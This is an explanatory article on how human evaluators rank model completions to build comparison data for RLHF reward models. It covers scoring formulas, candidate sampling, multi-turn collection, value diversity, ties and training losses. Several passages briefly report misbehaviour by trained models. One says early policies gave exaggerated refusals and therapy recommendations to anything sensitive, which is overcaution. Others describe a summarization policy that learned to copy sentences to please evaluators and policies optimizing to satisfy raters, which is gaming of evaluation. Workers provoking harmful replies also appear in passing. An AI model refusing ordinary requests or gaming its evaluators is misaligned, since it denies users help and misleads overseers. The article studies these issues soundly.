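# How Human Evaluators Rank Model Completions to Build Comparison Data for Reward Models

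## What is comparison data, and what is it used for?

Comparison data are records of which of two responses a person preferred, where a language model wrote both responses to the same request. AI developers collect these records in large numbers and train a second model on them to predict which response people will prefer. They then use those predictions to further train the first model. The whole procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that does what its user asks.

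Suppose a user writes that they poured bleach into a slow bathroom drain an hour ago, and asks about adding vinegar. The developer has the model generate four answers. A person ranks the four answers, and weeks later a reward model gives each one a numerical score.

| | What the answer tells the user | Person's rank | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Don't, because bleach and vinegar release chlorine gas. Open a window, rinse the bleach away with water, then try a plunger. | 1 | 2.0 |
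| B | Don't, because bleach and vinegar release chlorine gas. | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | Ask a plumber. | 3 | −0.5 |
| D | Go ahead, the foam will clear the blockage. | 4 | −3.0 |

A turn of a conversation is the user's message and the model's reply. Each of the four texts is a completion, and the person who orders them is an evaluator (also called a labeler, annotator or rater in published work). A comparison is a pair of completions for the same turn with the preferred one marked, so this ordering contains six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The reward model produces the right-hand column. The policy is the language model that developers train to write completions with high scores.

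The evaluator supplied only the order of the completions, not scores such as the 2 for A. Most of the rest of this section explains how the reward model can arrive at such a score and what the score means.

Training runs in three stages, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for InstructGPT, a series of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a model has to respond to), and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine completions per prompt for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. The third stage, reinforcement learning, involves no ranking. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes a completion, the reward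 model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring completions more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from the first-stage model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike the completions the contractors ranked.

The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning requires far more judgements than people can give. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained their policy on two million scored completions, but had only 5,000 human judgements for the simpler of their tasks.

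### From preferences to scores

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of completion A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two completions have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 between the scores gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. In the drain case, the reward model predicts that an evaluator will put A above B about 73 times in 100 and will almost never put D above A. The other 27 might come from different people with different tastes, or from the same person on a worse day, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases.

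Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The gap between two scores gives the odds that an evaluator prefers the higher-scoring completion. A gap of 1 means odds of $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1.

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores in the table would leave every prediction unchanged, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish the two sets of scores. The zero point is therefore a convention, which developers choose after training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged 0. Doubling all the scores, however, would widen the gap between A and B to 2 and change the prediction from 73% to 88%.

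Evaluators only compare completions of the same turn, so the data don't show whether a score of 2 for an answer about drains is worth as much as a 2 for a poem about autumn. This does less harm to reinforcement learning than one might expect, because adding a constant to every score for a turn doesn't change the order of its completions. It seems more serious that a score doesn't show whether a completion is good in absolute terms. If all four completions had recommended vinegar, the evaluator would still have had to rank one of them first, and the resulting comparisons would have looked like any others.

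The formula also assumes that one number per completion is enough. Suppose evaluators prefer a first completion to a second 73% of the time, and the second to a third 73% of the time. Under the formula, the reward model must then predict that they prefer the first to the third 88% of the time, whatever they actually choose. It also cannot represent a circle, in which people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In *Lecture 8*, a set of slides from his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that real preferences break this assumption in several ways. They drift during and after labeling, depend on how someone frames the question, can be circular when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one. He still presents the formula as the basis of reward modeling. The reinforcement learning stage needs a single score, and an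 imperfect one has proved good enough to train useful models.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Comparison data is useful for tasks where nobody can write a rule that scores text directly. A program can check an arithmetic answer, but nobody has such a rule for a summary, a story or a piece of advice, and the substitutes are crude. Researchers on summarization long relied on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get the facts wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier criticism that ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly. The paper's own reward model predicted people's preferences better than ROUGE did, and people preferred summaries optimized against the reward model to summaries optimized against ROUGE.

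Most requests are also open-ended. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers. Classification and question answering, which suit automatic measures, made up about 18%.

A developer could instead stop after the first stage and rely on imitation alone. Stiennon and colleagues object that imitation treats every departure from the human text the same way, whether the model invents a fact or chooses a different synonym. It also teaches the model to reproduce weak examples along with good ones, and someone has to write those examples. Lambert argues in his slides that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. If so, training on comparisons could make a model better than the people who wrote its examples. This is plausible, but the slides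 include no measurements of it.

There is some evidence that training on comparisons improves models beyond what imitation alone achieves. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, evaluators preferred the finished InstructGPT to the version trained only by supervised fine-tuning 73% of the time. In the summarization work, evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) For a model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. Length accounts for some of the advantage, because the policies had learned to write longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the largest policy's figure by only about five percentage points.

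Evaluators compare completions instead of grading each one partly because grades are hard to interpret. Lambert gives the example of a correct sentence about Paris that an annotator rates 4 out of 5. It is hard to know why the sentence lost a point, or whether another annotator's 4 would mean the same thing. Both annotators can say which of two sentences about Paris is better without first agreeing on a scale. Ziegler and colleagues report that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers on synthetic tasks. They report this in a footnote without figures, so it explains their choice more than it proves a general fact about human judgement. According to Lambert, nearly everyone now trains on pairs with one completion marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and keeps ratings only as supplementary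 data. Ouyang and colleagues also trained their reward model on rankings, although their contractors graded overall quality from 1 to 7 during evaluation.

### How the method reached language models

Researchers first used human comparisons in this way to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and a group at OpenAI then applied the method to text. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Evaluators picked the best of four continuations, and after 5,000 such choices people preferred the trained model to the original 86% of the time. For summarization the team collected 60,000 judgements, but the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Evaluators liked the result, possibly because some of them took copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Stiennon and colleagues returned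 to summarization in 2020 with larger models and posts from Reddit. They showed evaluators two summaries at a time, kept in close touch with them through training and a shared chat room, and released 64,832 comparisons. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to whatever customers typed. Evaluators preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

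That last result also shows that comparisons can be used to measure a finished model. The method is the same, except that the completions come from two different models and nobody trains on the outcome. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have the same pool of people supply the training data and then judge the result. A win then shows that the policy has learned to please those evaluators, but not whether their choices captured what the developers cared about. Measurement by comparison has since become a business. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, by Lambert's account.

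### What developers collect now

Since 2022, developers have found ways to get a training signal without human evaluators. In mathematics and programming, they can reward a correct final answer or a passing test. They can also build comparisons automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a reply that follows an instruction such as "all lowercase" with one that ignores it. For other tasks, they can have an AI model judge the replies. Lambert says human preferences are left for cases with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

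Developers still pay people for this work. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection presumably means choosing between completions, as described above, though Anthropic does not explain the task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data, along with instruction tuning data and reinforcement learning data, among the material for post-training (the training that follows a model's first pass over raw text). Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which customers upload prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, to teach a model preferences that are hard to capture with labels or demonstrations. The service is evidence of demand for this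 data format, but not of how Google trains its own models.

The volume of comparison data is harder to establish. The best public figure is a second-hand one for Anthropic, from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about a risk report the company published in August. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms without the usual biological-weapons filters, and they generated around 133 million exchanges with its models. These exchanges can't all be counted as comparisons, because most of these people could hold open-ended conversations and some had the job of provoking bad behaviour. But if only one exchange in a thousand ended in a comparison, that would make about 133,000 comparisons, twice as many as in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released.

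Anthropic's paragraph on its workers gives no such numbers and does not compare their judgements with those of AI judges or automatic checks. The claim that people now mainly judge the cases without a right answer is therefore based on Lambert's general description, and no developer's accounts confirm it. He calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of post-training. Laboratories normally keep their detailed instructions on what evaluators should prefer private, and contracts often forbid a buyer to release the data. By his figures, a typical contract costs around $500,000, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while still working out the goals and the method.

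## Where do the completions for each turn come from?

In the drain example, one model wrote all four answers to the same question. The answers could differ because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with some randomness at each step. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Drawing "Don't" instead of "Go" early on changes the rest of the answer. The simplest way to fill a candidate set (the completions an evaluator sees for one turn) is therefore to run one model several times on the same conversation.

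A setting known as temperature controls how random these draws are. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same text and there is nothing to compare. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 models, some of which had a recommended temperature of 0. They raised it to 1 so that two replies to the same message would differ enough.

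The best temperature also changes with training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's range of answers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta had to raise the temperature to compensate. When Meta drew 10 to 100 samples from an RLHF-trained chat model and kept the one with the highest reward-model score, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best.

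Developers can also draw the candidates from different models. For Llama 2, Meta took the two replies from two variants of its model and also varied the temperature. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same method for the next generation. The two models could differ in their training data and recipe, so one might be stronger at code. Some of the Llama 3 data also contains a third, edited reply, which ranks above the other two.

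For some of the candidates, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had the model generate several replies, most often 16, and used an early reward model to select which ones to show. When the workers pointed out that this slowed the chat down, the team raised their pay.

Finally, a developer can ask one model for several different answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this to build a dataset called Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They argue that neither temperature sampling nor using more models gives enough variety.

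### A conversation, turn by turn

In Anthropic's set-up, a paid worker types a request into a chat and sees two replies. The worker chooses the better one and indicates how strongly they prefer it. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, and the worker types the next message. A typical conversation gives about four comparisons, each containing the conversation so far and two possible continuations.

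The answer a worker chooses at one turn determines what the later turns are about. Suppose the worker with the blocked drain chooses answer A, which correctly warns about chlorine gas, and then asks how long to keep the window open. Both new replies continue from that warning. If the worker had chosen D, both would continue from dangerous advice, and the next comparison would mostly show which reply corrects the mistake better.

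Four well-documented collections differ in how they run this loop.

| | Bai and colleagues | Llama 2 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the opening message | Worker | Evaluator | Participant | Evaluator, or a fixed list |
| Candidates per turn | 2 | 2 | Up to 4, then 2 | 4 |
| Where the candidates come from | One Anthropic model or two | Two variants of Llama 2's chat model | 4 of 21 models, then the favourite | One Llama model, mostly prompted for diverse answers |
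| What the evaluator gives | A choice and its strength | A choice and its strength | A score for each reply | A choice, often with a reason |
| Typical length | About 4 comparisons | 3.9 turns on average | 3.4 turns on average | 2 to 4 turns |
| Size | About 162,000 comparisons | About 1.4 million comparisons | 27,172 turns | 233,319 choices |

Bai and colleagues continue the conversation from the chosen reply. In PRISM, the model with the highest score on the first turn answers the rest of the conversation. Meta doesn't specify which reply the conversation continues from in its description of the Llama 2 procedure, and neither do Zhang and colleagues in their main text. It is probably the chosen reply, though other arrangements exist. When Meta's annotators wrote multi-turn prompts for evaluating Llama 2, some talked only to ChatGPT and some only to Llama 2. Others used both models, either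 keeping the better reply at each turn or alternating between them.

Letting evaluators write their own messages brings in a wide range of topics, and developers can guide what they write. Meta asked its annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones as the model improved. But two evaluators rarely judge the same candidates, so nobody can tell whether they would have agreed. Community Alignment therefore includes some fixed opening prompts. For 2,582 of these, at least ten people judged the same set of candidates. The evaluators still write every message after the first.

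PRISM gives its participants the most freedom. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Each person was asked to hold six conversations, with two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on a subject that people around them disagree about. For each opening message, the software picked four of the 21 models at random and dropped any that failed or took longer than 30 seconds. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The researchers chose a slider because scores can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse, though they concede that a slider demands more of people and adds noise. They also told the models to keep replies to about 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings.

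After the first turn, PRISM participants compared two samples from the model they had liked best. Average scores rose and the gap between the highest and lowest score shrank, as expected when the same model writes both replies. These later turns make up about 70% of the dataset, which has 27,172 turns across 8,011 conversations. Most of PRISM therefore captures small differences between replies from one model, and the comparisons between models that make it unusual occur only in the first turn.

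The rule for continuing caused a more serious problem at Anthropic. For a separate dataset on harm, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and choose the more harmful reply. In training, the other reply counts as preferred. But the harmful reply stayed in the conversation, which tended to get worse as it went on. The data contained many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, few examples of how to handle a dangerous request well.

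Early policies trained on this data gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The team's explanation is that a flat refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on if the data contains nothing better. It had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. Judging by the score distributions, the team's explanation seems plausible to me, but the team did not run a full comparison with the opposite rule.

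It partly fixed the problem by using more prompts about ordinary help during reinforcement learning, and it advises other developers to have people choose the better reply. But in early trials, workers who were trying to provoke harmful answers found it confusing to then pick the least harmful one, and they made mistakes.

### How different should the candidates be?

Evaluators struggle to rank candidates that are nearly the same. Meta asked its annotators to rate how much better the chosen reply was on a four-level scale, then checked how often its helpfulness reward model predicted their choice. The model was right for 81% of the pairs marked "significantly better", 68% of those marked "better", 61% of those marked "slightly better" and 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Guessing would give 50%. Human evaluators also agreed with each other less on similar pairs. Bai and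 colleagues excluded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

Very unequal candidates are easy to rank, but the reward model soon learns little from them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a comparison pushes the two scores in proportion to the probability the reward model had given the opposite choice. For A over D in the drain example, with a gap of 5, that probability is 0.7%. For A over B, with a gap of 1, it is 27%, so the comparison pushes the scores about 40 times as hard. Once the reward model has learned to give low scores to advice to mix bleach and vinegar, more pairs like A and D add almost nothing.

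The closest pairs are the most valuable for some purposes, as this reasoning suggests. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the public website that later became the company Arena, describes how the site concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance because their order was the least certain. The site was ranking whole models and had about 8,000 votes for each, so the noise in single votes averaged out. But a pair of completions in a training set often gets only one vote, and on a near-tie that vote is close to random. Meta goes further and holds that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the policy, though it gives no figures.

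The most useful pairs probably differ in one respect that people care about and the reward model hasn't learned yet. For example, two answers might give the same warning, but only one explains what to do next. Such pairs get harder to find as models improve. Over Meta's 14 weekly batches, the share of pairs with a negligible difference rose sharply because both replies were now good.

### Why developers keep collecting new candidates

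Training changes the policy even with a penalty on drift, so the reward model has to score completions unlike those it learned from. Meta warns that this can quickly reduce the reward model's accuracy, so it gathered new comparisons from its latest models before each new round of training. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Meta ran six rounds in the same way for Llama 3.

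Bai and colleagues tested whether new candidates help. They updated their policy about once a week for five weeks and had workers compare its replies. Then they trained two policies with identical settings on datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only replies from the original model. The other contained equal parts of these, the filtered replies and the replies from the updated policies. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixed dataset. The amount of data doesn't explain this preference, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the updated policies from that of the filter. The workers had probably also improved at the task by the time they produced the later data.

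New candidates are also harder to judge. The team's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of workers' choices between replies from the original model, 70% for the filtered replies and 67% for those from the updated policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, the team showed workers replies from several versions at once to keep some variety.

Older data is still useful. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls data gathered independently of the model in training "off-policy". Such data is easier to get, since much of it is public, and often more diverse. Meta started with public datasets of this kind while it collected its own data. It later saw no harm from them and kept them in its training data, partly in the hope that they would make the reward model harder to exploit.

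### When all the candidates lean the same way

Resampling keeps the candidates close to what the policy now writes, but it can't add answers that the policy never gives. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, evaluators can't choose it, and the data won't show that anyone wanted it.

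To find out how common this is, the team first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help in talking to one's mother, and picked one of four answers for each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had selected the other three by hand to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

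Most of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and a say in decisions. The team scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along the dimension and averaged the scores for each person. These averages varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries.

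The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, 20 times each at a temperature of 1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Developers have since replaced some of these models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may behave differently.

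The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case in which a person picked the default Llama answer. People picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options. When the researchers put these choices back in, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values and the traditional–secular dimension stayed balanced. The survey therefore shows that people want different things, but not that 59% of them dislike what models usually write.

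The results for candidate sets don't depend on that exclusion. When the team drew four answers from a model at a temperature of 1, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one with survival values. Changing the temperature did not reliably help. Randomly drawn answers can differ in most of their words and still express the same outlook.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling as a remedy, in which having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by giving a single model the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in a single output, so it can make each answer different from the ones before it. Separate runs can't do this because none has access to the others. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival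 values from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction mentions neither.

The team then tested what models could learn from each kind of candidate set. For the opening prompts in PRISM, it prepared three sets of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, the original PRISM replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one Llama model. A GPT-4o judge, standing in for a person with a particular value, picked the preferred answer in each pair. The team used these choices to steer two Llama models towards that value with four methods. One method put examples in the prompt, and the other three trained the model further.

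Models trained with the three methods on independent samples, even samples from 21 models, beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on negatively correlated samples won about 70% to 90% of the time. The improvement extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. Presumably a model learns little about either secular or religious preferences from a set in which every answer is secular.

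The same judge, GPT-4o, picked the preferred answers and decided which model won. Zhang and colleagues argue that the comparison between the three datasets is fair even if the judge makes mistakes, because it was the same for all three. It agreed with human labels on 120 pairs 86% of the time for the traditional–secular dimension and 78% for the other. But it may well make more mistakes when two answers are nearly alike, which would put the independent samples at a further disadvantage. A win also shows that a model has learned what GPT-4o classifies as traditional, which may not be what a religious person in Brazil or India would choose.

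The two value dimensions are also a narrow test. The researchers acknowledge that these dimensions don't cover all the ways people's values differ, and that participants may have chosen answers for other reasons. They argue that the dimensions are enough for a negative result, since a model that can't learn such broad differences from a dataset is unlikely to learn finer ones from it. That is fair, but it doesn't show how well the method works for differences in tone, detail or humour, where ordinary sampling might do better.

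Community Alignment, the dataset from this work, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each choice among four answers seems to count as one comparison, although it yields three pairs. Evaluators explained 44% of their choices. The median evaluator held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to study what one person consistently prefers.

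Negatively correlated sampling works against the reasons for resampling. A model instructed to "represent diverse values" writes answers that differ from its default ones, and a reward model that learns mainly from them might judge the policy's ordinary output less well. Community Alignment uses three diverse answers and one default Llama answer in the first turn of each conversation, so its evaluators compare the unusual replies with an ordinary one.

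## How does a ranking become training data?

Reward models learn from comparisons, but evaluators often give a favourite, a full ordering or a set of scores instead. The developer then has to convert these judgments into comparisons. The usual formats yield different amounts of data for the four answers about the blocked drain.

| Format | What the evaluator gives | Comparisons | What stays unknown |
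|---|---|---|---|
| One pair with a strength | A is "slightly better" than B | 1 | Everything about C and D |
| Best of four | A | 3 | The order of B, C and D |
| Full ordering of four | A, B, C, D | 6 | How far apart they are |
| Separate scores from 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | Up to 6 | The order of any two with equal scores |

A set of K completions contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each completion can be paired with K−1 others, and multiplying K by K−1 counts every pair twice. Four completions therefore give 6 comparisons, and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine completions per prompt to collect comparisons faster. Their roughly 33,000 prompts would yield between 198,000 and about 1.2 million comparisons if the contractors never tied two completions.

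Much of the time saved is reading time, because an evaluator has to understand the user's request before judging any reply to it. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as their reason for showing four continuations at once. But people can
compare only a few items at a time, according to research cited in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which includes a recommendation to show no more than seven. The longest InstructGPT rankings exceeded that limit.

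The 36 comparisons from one ranking also provide less information than 36 separate judgements. When an evaluator ranks nine completions, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. With four completions, judging each of the six pairs separately could produce 64 different sets of answers. Only 24 of these match a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

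### What happens to ties

When an evaluator can't separate B from C, the simplest treatment is to drop the tied pair, which leaves five comparisons instead of six. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project on the values behind people's preferences, did this in a study where 982 people ranked three completions per prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, left out the ties and used the rest to test a scoring method.

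Dropping a tie discards the information that the two completions are about equally good. A developer can keep that information by counting the tie as half a win for each completion, which trains the reward model to give them similar scores.

Another approach is to forbid ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which annotators compared two responses and had to choose one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The only other option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that naming a winner would be pointless. The team wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences.

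Ties reappeared when the team combined the answers. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and the team coded their choices from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It then averaged the three most similar answers and rounded to a whole number. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average of −1, −1 and 1 rounds to 0, so this two-to-one majority counts as no preference. In total, 22% of the pairs ended up with no preference, and the team left them out of training. It had already dropped another 10% because even the three most similar answers were more than two steps apart. This left 7,118 pairs.

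This filtering raised the measured agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the cases on which people disagreed is bound to raise agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

Scoring responses separately also produces ties. The same annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two responses that both score 3 give no comparison. But in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the annotators' combined choice favoured one response. In early experiments, the Nvidia team had converted the scores into comparisons and found the results "comparatively lackluster". The team suspects that people who rate responses one at a time aren't thinking about which they would choose.

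### From six comparisons to one loss

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that is high when the reward model predicts the evaluator's choices badly. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. For a whole ranking, Ouyang and colleagues average over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big)$$

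The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, where $w$ is the preferred completion and $l$ is the other. $\binom{K}{2}$ equals K(K−1)/2, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the reward model is early in its training and still scores answer D too high. Its scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5.

| Comparison | Gap in scores | Predicted probability | Loss |
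|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.079 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.474 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 |

The mean loss is 0.264. A reward model that gave all four answers the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on every pair, so this one has already learned something. B over C, the pair with the closest scores, accounts for 30% of the total loss, while A over D accounts for only 5%.

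Averaging also keeps long rankings from dominating. A nine-way ranking has 36 pairs and a four-way ranking has six, so without averaging the longer one could count up to six times as much. With averaging, each prompt has the same weight, and a pair from the nine-way ranking counts a sixth as much as a pair from the four-way one. This seems right, given how much the 36 pairs overlap.

The overlap caused a more practical problem. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it began to memorize its training examples and got worse at predicting new ones. Each completion appears in K−1 pairs, so in a shuffled dataset answer A appears three times and a completion from a nine-way ranking appears eight times, and each appearance can change the model's parameters again. This model tended to overfit when trained on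 the same data more than once, and shuffling the pairs had much the same effect as running through the data several times.

The solution was to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training example. The reward model scores each of the four drain answers once, and the software computes all six losses from those scores and uses them in one update. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on comparisons held out of training. The method also takes far less computation. By their count, a nine-way ranking takes 9 runs of the reward model instead of 36. Those runs account for much more of the computation in training than the subtraction that follows.

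Overlapping pairs can also inflate a reward model's test accuracy. If someone split the shuffled comparisons at random, A over B and B over C might land in the training data and A over C in the test data, where it would be easy to predict from the other two. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by splitting their prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets.

### A ranking as a series of choices

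There is a way to train on a ranking without breaking it into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model, named after work by Plackett and by Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The evaluator picks the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the chance of picking a completion is proportional to $e$ raised to its score:

$$P(A, B, C, D) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}+e^{r(D)}} \cdot \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}+e^{r(D)}} \cdot \frac{e^{r(C)}}{e^{r(C)}+e^{r(D)}}$$

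With the scores from the example, the three factors are 0.598, 0.547 and 0.731. Their product is about 0.24, so the reward model gives this ranking a 24% chance. Equal scores would give each of the 24 possible rankings about 4%. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 1.43 for the whole ranking.

Ziegler and colleagues used only the first factor, since their evaluators named just a favourite. The loss for a choice $b$ was

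$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r(b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(i)}}$$

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which must be a mistake, because training would then make the chosen continuation less likely. If the evaluator picks A in the drain example, the loss is −log 0.598, or 0.515. The team could also have recorded the choice as three comparisons (A over B, A over C and A over D). With these scores, that would push A's score up about 30% harder, because it treats one decision as three.

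The two ways of handling a full ranking differ in the same way. They give the same probability for any single pair, so the chance that A finishes somewhere above B is 73% under the Plackett–Luce model, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But they differ in how they combine pairs. Adding the six pair losses is equivalent to multiplying the six probabilities in the table, which gives 0.21. This would be the chance of all six results if the evaluator had judged each pair independently, with some probability left over for circular answers that no ranking can contain. The Plackett–Luce model instead divides the whole 100% among the 24 possible rankings.

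So the pairwise method is, strictly speaking, wrong about how the data came about. Zhu and colleagues asked how much this matters. They studied a simplified reward model in which a fixed network turns each completion into a list of $d$ numbers, and training only sets the weight of each number in the final score. They also assumed that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model for some true set of weights. Under these assumptions they proved that both methods converge on the true weights as the data grows. For the pairwise method, the main part of the error is at most proportional to

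$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails and $n$ is the number of rankings. It's worth noting that $n$ doesn't count pairs. To halve this bound a developer needs four times as many rankings, however many completions each one contains.

The two methods differ in how much data they need. Zhu and colleagues show that with enough rankings, the Plackett–Luce method has less random error than the pairwise one. Their error bound for smaller samples is worse for the Plackett–Luce method, by a factor that grows with the square of K, but they attribute this to a loose proof. In simulations with between 10 and 500 rankings, both methods' errors shrank as the data grew. The Plackett–Luce method was more accurate, and its advantage was larger with nine items per ranking than with four.

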